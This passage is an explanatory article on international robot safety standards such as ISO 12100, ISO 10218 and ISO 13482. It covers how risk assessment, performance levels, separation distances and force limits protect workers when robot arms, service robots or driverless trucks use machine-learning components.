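# Safety standards for robots and how they treat machine learning

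## What is a robot safety standard, and what does it ask for?

A robot safety standard is a technical document with rules for designing, testing and installing a robot so that it does not injure people. Engineers from manufacturers, safety authorities and research institutes write the standards in committees, and national delegations vote on them. The basic ideas date from a time when machines did only what engineers had programmed them to do. Many robots now learn part of their behaviour from data through machine learning, and the committees are still working out how their rules apply to these robots.

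A robot arm in a factory lifts boxes from a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet. A few times each shift, a box jams and a worker walks in to free it. The arm has to stop when the worker enters its area.

### Who writes the standards, and what force they have

Two organisations publish most of the international standards. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic equipment. Technical committees draft the standards. ISO/TC 199 handles the safety of machinery in general, and ISO/TC 299 handles robots. Countries take part through national mirror committees. In Britain, a BSI subcommittee prepares the national position on functional safety, and industry groups can nominate people to it, according to The 61508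 Association's *Standards Development*.

A small group of experts first writes a working draft of the standard. The technical committee then studies the next version, the committee draft. Once the committee reaches consensus, ISO issues a draft International Standard, which at least 75% of the members casting a vote must approve. A final draft then needs a confirming vote with the same threshold before publication, as ISO (2026) explains in its July bulletin. IEC follows much the same process, but uses a "committee draft for vote" instead of a draft International Standard.

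These votes can fail. ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), sets out the general principles of machine safety, and ISO has been trying to replace it. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running account by the consultancy IBF Solutions, lists two rejected drafts, one from December 2024 and one from late 2025. France's labour ministry objected, among other things, that a diagram on "tolerable risk" would let manufacturers avoid the risk reduction that EU law requires. A third draft went out for comment in the summer of 2026 with the diagram unchanged.

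ISO also publishes documents with less authority. A Technical Specification contains requirements for provisional use. A Technical Report contains only information and advice, according to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), part 1 of the report series ISO/TR 22100. ISO's early documents on machine learning in machinery and in functional safety were Technical Reports, so they contain no requirements for manufacturers to meet.

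Even a full International Standard is voluntary, but law or a contract can give it weight. In the EU, a manufacturer who follows a standard listed in the Official Journal may presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A factory can make standards part of the contract by naming them in its purchase order for a robot arm. Buyers may also ask for a certificate from a test body such as DGUV Test, which belongs to the German accident insurers. But the British edition of ISO 12100, BSI's *EN ISO 12100* (2010), carries a warning that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

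### Types A, B and C

ISO sorts machinery safety standards into types A, B and C. The type-A standard, ISO 12100, covers concepts and principles that apply to every machine. A type-B standard covers one safety aspect, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. ISO 13849-1 and its IEC counterpart, IEC 62061, are type-B standards for the parts of a control system that keep people safe. Other type-B standards cover guards, emergency stops or safety distances. A type-C standard covers one kind of machine in detail. ISO 10218 is the type-C standard for industrial robots, including the arm at the pallet.

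Where the documents conflict, type C prevails over types A and B. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and found that both are type-C standards. The rule makes sense because the people who write type-C standards know the particular machine, how workers really use it and what accidents it has caused.

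Even when a type-C standard takes precedence, the manufacturer has to check what it covers. Under the procedure in ISO/TR 22100-1, a designer first looks for a type-C standard, then checks that its scope fits the machine and that it deals with every significant hazard. If it leaves out a hazard, the designer goes back to ISO 12100 and carries out a full risk assessment for that hazard, using type-B standards as help. Finally, the designer documents all of this. A manufacturer whose robot presents a hazard from learned behaviour therefore has to deal with that hazard even if the robot's type-C standard does not mention it.

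### Risk assessment, step by step

ISO 12100 defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Harm means injury or damage to health; damage to property, animals or the environment lies outside the standard. The designer takes five steps in a fixed order:

1. Determine the limits of the machine. For the arm these include the boxes it may lift, the space it can reach, its working life, and any misuse that a designer can readily predict, such as a worker who climbs in without switching it off.
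2. Identify the hazards in every phase of the machine's life. The arm could crush someone against the pallet, drop a box or start up unexpectedly. Setting up, cleaning and clearing jams deserve particular attention because they bring people close.
3. Estimate the risk of each hazard. Severity is one element. Probability is the other, and it depends on how often people are near, how likely a dangerous event is and whether they could still avoid the harm.
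4. Evaluate the result and decide whether the risk needs reducing.
5. Eliminate the hazard or reduce its risk, then go round again, since a new fence can create a new place to be trapped.

The procedure is based on the assumption that a hazard will sooner or later hurt someone if nobody deals with it. A design that is acceptable today may become unacceptable once engineers can build an equivalent machine with lower risk.

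The third draft of the revised ISO 12100 brings machine learning into this procedure. According to *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), a call for comments from the Finnish standards body SFS, the draft's scope covers the main implications of machine learning for safety, which the scope of the 2010 edition did not include. IBF Solutions finds two concrete additions. Designers would consider restrictions on the use of AI when they set the machine's limits, and they would count "unintended self-developing behaviour" among the states in which a machine can cause harm. For detail, the draft refers to part 5 of the Technical Report series, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), which covers only machine learning applications designed to act within specific limits. The draft adds machine learning to what designers consider but gives them no method for judging how far to trust a learned component.

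### The order of risk reduction

When a risk needs reducing, the designer must try safe design first, even if another remedy is cheaper. For example, the designer might choose a lighter, slower arm, or change the layout so that boxes jam outside the arm's reach and nobody has to go in.

Guards and protective devices come next, for the risks that design cannot remove. A guard is a physical barrier, such as a fence. A protective device is any other safeguard, such as a light curtain, which detects a person who interrupts its beams. The choice between them depends on the hazard. For example, if the gripper might throw a box, a fence might stop the box, but a light curtain would not.

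The last step is to inform users about the remaining risks through warnings, markings and the instruction handbook. IFA (2017), the research institute of the German accident insurers, accepts information as the remedy only in exceptional cases, where technical protection is not economically reasonable. A "keep out" sign would not be enough for the arm.

### Safety functions and their grades

Suppose the designer installs a laser scanner that detects anyone who crosses a line on the floor. Detecting the worker and stopping the arm is a safety function, meaning a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Counting the boxes is not a safety function, because a wrong count puts nobody in more danger. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on safety functions working correctly when needed.

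A chain of parts carries out a safety function. The scanner senses the worker, a safety controller processes the signal, and the motor drives brake the arm and then cut the power that turns its joints. This automatic halt is called a protective stop, and work can resume once the worker has left. In an emergency stop, a person triggers the halt, usually with a red button. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) uses these two stops as its examples of safety functions.

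ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of ISO 13849-1, defines five grades of reliability for the chain, called performance levels (PL), from a to e. If the type-C standard does not fix the required level, the designer can find it with a decision tree based on whether the injury would be irreversible, such as death or the loss of a limb, whether someone is in the danger zone often or for long, for instance more than once every fifteen minutes, and whether that person could still get out of the way. Here the required level is d, because a blow from the arm can kill, the worker goes in only a few times a shift, and the arm moves too fast to dodge.

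IEC 61508, the functional safety standard for all industries, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4 instead. IEC 62061 applies the same scale to machinery but stops at SIL 3, because machines do not pose the risks that SIL 4 is meant for. Both scales are based on how often dangerous failures occur, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to protect anyone. The table follows IFA's comparison, and the last column converts each range into years of non-stop operation.

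| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Average time to one dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | about 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | about 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | about 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

There are two scales for the same purpose by historical accident, and ISO and IEC tried to fix this. In a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, 90% of 715 respondents used ISO 13849-1. A joint standard was to follow, but ISO/TC 199 abandoned it in October 2015 after heated argument among the experts. Both documents remain in use, and IEC's *Amendment 2* (2026) updated IEC 62061 in March 2026.

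To check whether the arm reaches level d, the designer adds up the failure rates along the chain. Suppose the scanner has 8 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the controller 2 × 10⁻⁸ and each of six motor drives 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ (invented but plausible figures). The sum is 1.06 × 10⁻⁶, which just misses level d. The designer then needs better drives, or an argument that some of the six cannot hurt a person standing at that spot.

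A high grade requires more than good components. The grade also depends on the circuit's structure, in particular whether a second channel can still stop the arm after one fault. It depends too on the share of faults that automatic self-tests catch, and on protection against a single cause, such as overheating, that disables both channels at once.

### Random and systematic failure

The failure rates in that sum describe random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out or a wire breaking. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but engineers can estimate the failure rate from large numbers of similar parts.

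A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification or design, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Suppose the engineer drew the scanner's line for an arm with an empty gripper, but the arm takes longer to stop when it carries a heavy box. A worker who walks in briskly while the arm is moving a heavy box will be within reach before it stops. Only a change to the design removes the error, because a replacement scanner or a second scanner would use the same line.

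Software does not wear out, so its own faults are all systematic. A note in ISO 12100 excludes items consisting only of software from the standard's definition of "failure". Because software faults are systematic, the standards require programmers to follow a disciplined process, with a written specification, reviews and tests, rather than provide a failure rate. These measures become stricter as the required performance level rises. As software replaced relays and switches in safety functions, the focus of functional safety shifted from random failures towards systematic ones. ISO and IEC describe this shift in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a Technical Report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards has reissued word for word as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

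### What a machine learning component is

An engineer wrote the laser scanner's rule, which is to stop if something crosses the line. If the designer wants a camera that can tell a person from a box, nobody can write a rule that identifies a person in any picture, whatever the light or posture. Developers therefore collect thousands of pictures, mark the people in them, and train a mathematical model by running a program that adjusts the model's numbers until its answers match the marks. A machine learning component is a part of the robot's software whose behaviour comes from fitting to data in this way, instead of from an engineer's written instructions.

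The quality of such a component depends on its training data. If none of the training pictures showed a person crouching behind a pallet, the camera may miss a worker who does, and a programmer checking the code might find no error.

It also matters when the learning happens. In offline learning, the developers finish the training before sale, freeze the numbers and test the result, so the factory uses the component they tested. In online learning, the component keeps adjusting itself in use, so its behaviour can drift away from what the developers tested. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, treats this drift as undermining the demonstration of safety.

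A machine learning component can sit in several places in a robot, and its location determines which rules apply to it. In learned control, the component determines the arm's movements. The scanner and its protective stop can then stay as they were, without any learned components. They protect the worker whatever movement the software produces, provided that the line on the floor allows for the fastest and heaviest motion the arm can make.

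The machine learning component may instead detect people through a camera. If the camera replaces the scanner, the component is inside the safety function, and the arm will not stop if the component misses someone. The camera could also be used only to slow the arm early when someone approaches, while the scanner still triggers the stop. The component would then be outside the safety function, though it would still affect how often the scanner has to act.

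Finally, engineers may use machine learning while they design or test the robot, for example to propose where the scanner's line should run or to generate scenes for a simulated test. The finished arm need not run any machine learning. But if the proposed line is too close to the arm and no engineer notices, the robot will have a systematic failure built in.

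## How do the industrial robot standards protect people from a robot whose control is learned?

Suppose the factory replaces the palletising arm's program with a vision-language-action model, a machine learning component that works out the arm's movements from camera pictures and a written instruction such as "stack the boxes". Nobody can list in advance every movement the arm will now make. ISO 10218 can still protect the worker because it relies on separate safety functions that limit the arm's speed, force, position and distance from people. If the arm exceeds a limit, it stops, whatever software chose the movement.

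### Robots, applications and cells

ISO published the current edition of its industrial robot standard in February 2025, in two parts. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* is for robot manufacturers. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, since a bare arm has no gripper, task or workplace yet. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) is for integrators, who turn the arm into a working installation. Nelson Shea, who led the expert group that wrote the new edition, points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that a factory that buys an arm and sets it up itself also has to meet Part 2.

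Part 2 calls the installation a robot application. For the arm at the pallet, the application includes the gripper, the boxes, the task program and the conveyor. The application and its safeguards together form a robot cell. A cell does not need a fence, because a laser scanner or the robot's own safety functions may protect people instead.

Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot" any more. ISO holds that only an application can be collaborative, meaning that people and the robot share a safeguarded space for at least part of the task. The danger depends partly on what the robot is handling, so an arm that is harmless with a box of tissues might be dangerous with a blade.

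Both parts apply to workplaces that keep the public out, including warehouses and laboratories, and they assume that everyone near the robot is a working adult. They exclude medical robots, household robots, military robots and service robots that the public can approach. They also exclude some factory hazards, such as loads of molten metal or acid. An arm on a wheeled base counts as an industrial robot, but the standard does not cover the hazards created when it drives around.

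ISO defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes. The definition does not depend on how the control software was produced, so the standard still covers a palletising arm when a learned model controls it.

### What changed from the 2011 edition

In the new edition, Part 1 grew from 50 to 95 pages and Part 2 from 72 to 223, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which also reports that the US adopted the edition as R15.06-2025. Much of the added text spells out what the 2011 edition left careful readers to infer. The new edition requires the robot to have more than 20 safety functions, by Nelson Shea's count, up from only a few in 2011.

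Several of the additions matter for learned control. One safety function limits how long the robot takes to stop, and another limits how far it travels while stopping. A third, monitored standstill, lets the arm stay powered while it waits but triggers a stop if it moves.

The 2011 edition generally required performance level d for safety functions. The new edition gives each function its own default level. In the extract printed in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, level d is the default for the protective stop and for the function that limits the arm to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. The emergency stop needs only level c. An integrator may depart from a default only after a fuller risk assessment.

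Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak robots, whose moving parts weigh at most 10 kilograms, exert at most 50 newtons of force (about the weight of a 5-kilogram object) and move at most 250 millimetres per second. Hartmann and colleagues report that level b is enough for the safety functions of these robots. All other robots, including the palletising arm, belong to Class II and generally need level d.

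The committee also dropped the 2011 redundancy rule that a safety function must survive any single fault, which in practice usually meant two channels. A single channel with self-tests can now suffice if it has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 258 years of non-stop operation. A committee member from the chipmaker Analog Devices defends the change in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, partly by arguing that systematic failures are a bigger worry than random ones in complex technology.

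The requirements for robots that share space with people used to be in a separate 2016 Technical Specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO has moved most of them into Part 2, so an integrator who claims to follow the standard must now meet them. Both parts also require an assessment of cyber threats, which the 2011 edition did not cover.

In Europe the new edition gained legal weight on 7 September 2026, when the Official Journal listed both parts under the Machinery Directive.

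### Silence on machine learning

Neither part mentions AI or machine learning in its scope, its table of contents or its list of main changes. Hartmann and colleagues report no requirement on either subject.

ISO 10218 does not address learned control. It neither bans robots that use it nor exempts them, because both parts of the standard require a risk assessment under ISO 12100. But the standard gives no method for assessing what a learned model might make the arm do.

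Some of the standard's checks also suit a written program better than a learned model. Part 2 allows an optional high-speed mode in which a person watches the robot run its program while holding a switch that stops the robot when released. If the program is a fixed sequence of movements, a run without problems is good evidence that the next run will go the same way. A vision-language-action model computes the movement from each new camera image, so a successful run with an intact box is weaker evidence of how the arm will move when a box is torn.

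### Safety functions around an untrusted controller

A safety controller protects people by checking the robot's movement independently of the learned model, which cannot override it. The model outputs a proposed movement, and the robot's motion controller turns it into commands for the motors. As the arm moves, the safety controller reads the position sensors in the joints, calculates the arm's position and speed, and compares them with limits that the integrator has set. If the arm goes past a limit, the safety controller triggers a protective stop.

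A learned model might mistake a worker's sleeve for the edge of a box and send the arm towards it. A position limit stops the arm at the boundary of its permitted space. If the worker is inside that space, the arm must either stop when the worker gets too close or already be moving gently enough for contact to be safe.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of vision-language-action models, also rules out using them as unconstrained controllers in factories and calls for certified safety mechanisms around them. Its reasons are that a model may misread an instruction or detect an object that is not there, and that an industrial arm is strong enough to kill.

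With this arrangement, the integrator needs failure rates only for the scanner, the safety controller and the drives, which engineers already know how to assess. The learned model, whose mistakes are systematic, does not need one.

Keeping the safety limits separate from the learned model works only if the model cannot change them. If the learned software runs on a networked computer with access to the safety settings, a mistake or an attacker could raise the speed limit without anyone noticing. The new edition therefore requires protection against unauthorised changes and a checksum, which is a number calculated from the settings and used to detect changes to them.

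### Keeping the robot at a distance

Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from a person that it can always stop before contact. Part 2 has a binding annex, Annex L, on calculating the distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, write the classical rule as a limit on the robot's speed. Solved for distance instead, it becomes:

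S = vₕ × (tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣ × tᵣ + B + C + Z

S is the distance at which the robot must begin to react. The person walks towards the robot at speed vₕ throughout the reaction time tᵣ and the stopping time tₛ. The robot moves towards the person at speed vᵣ during the reaction time, then travels distance B while braking. C is the intrusion allowance, for a hand or arm that reaches past the point where the sensor detects the person. Z covers errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. Parma and colleagues use a single minimum distance in place of C and Z.

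The figures in the table are illustrative. The person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react. A robot moving at 1.0 metre per second needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. At 2.0 metres per second, with the same deceleration, it needs 0.6 seconds and 0.60 metres.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
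| Robot moves before braking starts | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.20 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Measurement uncertainty | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| **Separation distance** | **1.19 m** | **2.22 m** |

Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, because the robot starts twice as fast and takes twice as long to stop. The longer stop also gives the person more time to walk closer. An arm held to 250 millimetres per second would need only about 0.61 metres of separation from the person.

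The learned controller affects this sum only through the robot's maximum speed. The walking speed, the reaction time and both allowances do not depend on the controller, and the integrator can work out the stopping time and braking distance from the robot's speed and how hard the arm can brake. The integrator uses the highest speed that the safety function permits, even if the model usually moves the arm more slowly, so the calculation already allows for the model suddenly driving the arm straight at the worker.

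How hard the arm can brake depends on its load and reach. For robots without the new stopping limits, Part 1 requires manufacturers to measure stopping time and distance at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed, load and reach. An integrator who knows the arm's fixed path could use the figures for that path. With learned control, the cautious choice is to use the figures for the worst case, a fully loaded arm at full reach.

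The rule can also apply continuously, so that the robot slows down as someone approaches and speeds up as they leave. The example robot may move at about 0.52 metres per second when the worker is 0.8 metres away, and it must stand still once the distance falls below 0.46 metres.

This protection still assumes that the worker approaches no faster than expected and that the sensor detects them. A worker running at 3 metres per second would need 1.75 metres of separation instead of 1.19, so someone who trips or rushes in could reach the arm before it stops. A laser scanner or radar can detect the worker without any learned part, but a neural network used for this would need its own safety evidence.

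### Limiting the force of contact

Sometimes a worker and a robot have to be closer than any separation distance allows, for instance when they assemble the same part. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below set values. Part 2 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table, and the person cannot pull away. In transient contact, the robot bumps into someone who can recoil.

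ISO/TS 15066 set the limit for a clamped hand or finger at 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object. It allowed twice as much for a brief bump. Hartmann and colleagues found that ISO kept the old values when it moved them into Part 2, where Annex M lists limits for 29 regions of the body. The annex is not binding, but the binding text refers to it. Part 2 also requires a specific assessment of any contact with the face or head.

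Whether a contact is safe depends on both the force and the area it is spread over. A force of 140 newtons exerts 7 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 20 square centimetres of padding, but 1,400 on a metal edge with an area of 0.1 square centimetres. The standard therefore limits pressure as well as force, and integrators round off edges and add soft covers to reduce the pressure.

Many arms estimate contact force from motor currents or joint sensors and stop when it rises too high. This helps protect a person from being clamped, because the force builds up while the arm keeps pushing. When the arm bumps into someone, the force peaks within milliseconds, before any brake can act, so the arm must already be moving slowly enough. If the body part behaves roughly like a spring, doubling the speed doubles the peak force.

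Here, too, a speed limit protects the worker regardless of the model's output. But the integrator also has to measure the forces and pressures on the real installation, which requires knowing where contact can happen. Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators choose the critical measuring points from experience. An arm on a fixed path may have only a few places where it could trap a hand, but an arm controlled by a learned model may approach the table from many directions, including some the integrator never saw. The integrator can restrict the space the arm may enter, or measure with the worst posture and the hardest surface that the limits allow. Either choice removes some of the flexibility that the factory wanted from a learned controller.

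### What the protection costs

Keeping a robot at a distance from people takes floor space, and where there isn't enough, the robot has to slow down. Parma and colleagues measured this slowdown in a simulation of a robot that repeatedly picked up and put down objects while a person moved nearby. With a standard speed and separation module, the robot ran at 15% of its intended speed on average and finished 41 rounds in just over four hours.

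The standard module is slow because it assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot at a constant speed until the robot has stopped. The researchers instead used the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and the robot would come. In one version, the arm could swerve around the person. It finished 994 rounds, but it strayed far from its path and might have hit something else. In a second version, the arm mainly slowed down and had to stay within a narrow tube around the path, which made its average deviation 63% smaller than in the first.

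These figures come from one recording of human movement, so a factory where people seldom approach the robot would lose much less. They still show that much of the loss comes from cautious assumptions, and that measuring the person better could recover some of it. Doing so would make the safety function more complicated, and the whole function, including its new sensors and software, would have to reach level d.

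Researchers have begun to put similar filters around learned models. *VLPSA* (2026) describes one that corrects the movements proposed by a vision-language-action model, without retraining the model, so that the robot's body and the object it holds don't hit anything. The filter's mathematical guarantee depends on stated conditions. A performance level also requires evidence about the sensors, computers and software that run the filter.

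Power and force limiting needs no separation distance, but the robot has to move gently all the time because contact could come at any moment. Hartmann and colleagues expect that distance monitoring or a fence will often work better for fast applications. They also expect the measurements required for power and force limiting to lengthen commissioning and add to engineering costs.

### Where limits on movement are not enough

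Limits on speed and force do not make a sharp or hot object safe for a robot to carry near people. If the palletising arm picks up a box cutter that someone left on the conveyor, it may touch a worker well within the force limit and still cause a deep cut. ISO contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues to show that the size of a load is a poor guide to its danger.

The standard deals with this by treating the workpieces as part of the application. If an arm will handle boxes, for example, the integrator assesses the boxes and chooses a gripper and limits to suit them. This step is weaker for a robot that anyone can instruct in ordinary language, because nobody can list in advance everything it might pick up, so the integrator cannot assess every object.

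*ANNIE* (2025) turns rules from ISO/TS 15066 into tests for learned robots. One rule sets a minimum distance from people whenever the robot holds a dangerous tool. Applying such a rule automatically requires a way to recognise dangerous tools. If a camera with a neural network does this, the safety function again includes a machine learning component. It is simpler to treat every load as dangerous and keep people at the larger distance, or to design the gripper so that it can hold only boxes.

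The limits on speed, force and distance also do not prevent a dropped load. The arm can move slowly, stay in its permitted space and press on nobody, and the model can still open the gripper while a heavy box hangs above a worker's foot. Grippers that keep their hold during a power failure do not help, because the command to open is a normal one. The integrator could add a safety function that allows the gripper to open only when the arm is over the pallet, but would have to identify the need for it in the risk assessment, since checking the limits would not reveal it.

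Most of the safety functions also end by stopping the robot. The controller designed by Parma and colleagues likewise brakes as hard as it can if it finds no safe movement, because they consider a complete halt the safest response. This is nearly always true for an arm that stacks boxes.

Stopping the robot is less clearly safe when the arm has already clamped a hand, because an arm that holds its position may keep pressing. Part 1 therefore has requirements for moving the arm without drive power, so that others can free the person. A sudden stop can also injure someone. If a robot and a worker are carrying a heavy panel together and the robot halts, the worker may take the jolt or lose their grip.

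In such tasks the integrator has to work out what the robot should do instead of stopping, such as slowing down gradually or continuing to support the load under power. That behaviour becomes part of the safety function and has to work as reliably as the stop it replaces. The problem is more serious for a two-legged robot, which may fall on someone when its power is cut.

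## Which standards cover service, mobile and medical robots, and what do they say about a robot's own decisions?

ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that keep the public out. Robots in homes, shops and hospitals work among children, patients and visitors, who are untrained and may not get out of the way in time. Other standards cover these robots, depending on their purpose.

A robot's use can determine whether it is a medical robot or a service robot. ISO's guidelines on ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, give the example of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears (ISO, 2019). It is a medical robot if it makes up for a patient's weak legs, but a service robot if a nurse wears it to lift the patient.

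Several of these standards deal with decisions that a robot makes without a person, which they call autonomy. Autonomy is different from learning. A vacuum cleaner that turns round whenever it bumps into a wall is autonomous, even though an engineer wrote that rule. A surgical camera may use a neural network to sharpen the picture without making any decisions. A clause on autonomous decisions therefore applies to a machine learning component that makes decisions, but it may have been written without considering how such a component goes wrong.

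### Service robots: ISO 13482

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) was the first safety standard for service robots. It covers robots that directly improve people's quality of life, mainly three kinds. Mobile servant robots fetch objects or give information. Physical assistant robots, such as exoskeletons, support or strengthen the user's movements. Person carrier robots transport people. The standard excludes industrial and medical robots, toys, flying robots and anything faster than 20 kilometres per hour.

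Such a robot has to approach people and often touch them, so it can't work behind a fence and has to carry its protective devices with it. ISO also allows the robot to slow down or steer around a person instead of making a protective stop, provided that the safety functions for speed control and obstacle avoidance are reliable enough. If the robot protects people by steering around them, a machine learning component that chooses the path is part of the safety function.

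The standard recommends performance levels for typical safety functions, but the manufacturer's risk assessment can lead to a higher or lower level. In the guidelines' example method, the manufacturer scores each risk from 1 to 6 and decides which score is acceptable, normally with a written justification. When ISO published the standard, manufacturers had little outside data to help with this, and there were no complete, internationally recognised figures for how hard a robot can hit someone before causing pain or injury.

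One worked example in the guidelines is a servant robot for elderly people's homes. It is 1.5 metres tall, weighs 150 kilograms and fetches things on spoken command. The example restricts it to flat floors and harmless objects, so it may not carry knives or very hot items. A manual can easily state these limits, but a user may still ask the robot to fetch a knife.

### What ISO 13482 requires of autonomous decisions

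The 2014 edition has a clause on "hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". A separate clause covers errors in navigation and in localisation, which is how the robot works out where it is. According to BSI's consumer guide *Robots at your service*, the standard requires the manufacturer to make wrong decisions less likely and to limit the harm from any the robot still makes. For example, a person carrier should check that its passenger is sitting correctly before it moves off, and should stop only where the passenger can safely get out.

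The usual order of risk reduction applies here too. A manufacturer could first take the decision away from the robot by allowing it to stop only at fixed places, then add a seat switch that prevents the robot from moving without a seated passenger. Instructions to the passenger come last.

Both of BSI's examples have a right answer that a simple device can check. ISO acknowledged that it had such decisions in mind, since most personal care robots made only simple ones. It holds the manufacturer fully responsible for these decisions, rather than the robot or a user who follows the instructions, so the manufacturer must judge which decisions the robot can make without unacceptable risk. ISO expected to expand the clause as robots became more autonomous.

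A companion report from ISO (2020) describes test methods, including one for localisation and navigation and one for the reliability of autonomous decisions. It is a Technical Report, so a manufacturer can choose other tests.

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* criticises robot standards, including ISO 13482, for assuming that a robot's actions are known in advance. It adds that an emergency stop can hurt someone who is halfway into a sleeve or leaning on the robot for balance. The criticism about emergency stops is weaker against ISO 13482, because its guidelines accept responses other than stopping. The criticism about knowing actions in advance is harder to answer for a robot with learned control.

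### The revision of ISO 13482

ISO has been working on a second edition since 2021. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft that ISO members voted on between August and November 2024, widens the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, including professional ones. It adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, and it no longer covers person carriers. It also excludes robots that have their own standards, such as commercial cleaning robots.

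ISO registered the final draft of ISO 13482 on 24 July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The test house Intertek already uses the name "EN ISO 13482:2026" for its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but that does not prove that ISO has published the standard.

Judging by its table of contents and definitions, the 2024 draft changes little on autonomy. The clause is now titled "Autonomous decisions and actions", without the words "hazards" and "incorrect". The committee shortened several other titles in the same way, so the change is probably editorial. The 2014 edition defined autonomy as the ability to carry out tasks based on the robot's current state and sensing, without human intervention. The draft instead defines an autonomous mode, in which the robot completes its mission without direct human intervention. Both definitions apply equally to programmed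 and trained robots.

The expansion ISO expected had not happened by 2024. The clause is still about one page long, as it was in 2014, and the draft has no clause on machine learning, but it has a 17-page binding annex on how well safety functions must perform. The final draft may differ.

A robot in a public place can also cause harm that a test of its brakes would not reveal. For *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) evaluated two cleaning robots and a library robot over three years. Safety experts on the team had to adapt industrial tests, which assume healthy adult workers who know the risks. The team points out that a litter-collecting robot could pick up someone's medical supplies, or knock over a charcoal grill and scatter the embers. Picking up the medical supplies would be a wrong decision about what counts as litter, and the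 robot could make it while moving slowly and keeping its distance from everyone.

ISO is also drafting common requirements for service and industrial robots. The planned type-B standard, ISO 25874 (*Robotics — Safety requirements*), was still a working draft in April 2026.

### Driverless trucks: ISO 3691-4

ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification — Part 4* (2023) covers driverless trucks, which carry pallets and parts around factories and warehouses. Its examples include autonomous mobile robots, which plan their own routes instead of following a fixed track. It excludes trucks that run on rails or that a person drives by remote control.

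ANSI requires a driverless truck to be able to stop within the range at which it detects people. Its brakes must also engage automatically if the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering. For example, a truck that travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 1 metre per second every second covers 0.30 metres before braking and 1.13 metres while braking. The total is 1.43 metres, so a scanner that reaches 2 metres is enough. If oil on the floor halves the braking force, the truck needs 2.55 metres and may hit someone. To stop within 2 metres on that floor, it would have to travel at no more than about 1.3 metres per second.

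The standard therefore also covers the area where the truck drives. Austrian Standards stresses in its summary of the scope that the condition of this operating zone significantly affects safety. The site's operator must prepare the zone, and stricter rules apply where an aisle leaves a person no room to step aside.

Testers check person detection with two dark cylinders, one representing a standing person and the other a person lying down. Memmesheimer and colleagues report that the cylinders reflect only 2% to 6% of incoming light, which makes them hard for an optical sensor to detect. The test suits a laser scanner, which responds to reflected light whatever the object is, but it is poor evidence that a camera with a neural network will detect people. The network might detect a cylinder and miss a person, or the reverse.

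The scope of ISO 3691-4 does not mention machine learning. The scanner and brakes can stop the truck whatever route a learned planner chooses, as with learned control of an arm.

This protection can fail if the truck adjusts its speed or its scanner's range to the zone it is in. If the localisation system places the truck in an open hall when it is in a narrow aisle, the truck may drive too fast or scan too small an area. Localisation then affects the safety function, so a learned localisation system would need its own safety evidence. The manufacturer can avoid the problem by using the strictest settings everywhere, though this makes the truck slower. Another solution would be floor markers that a simple sensor reads.

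### Medical robots

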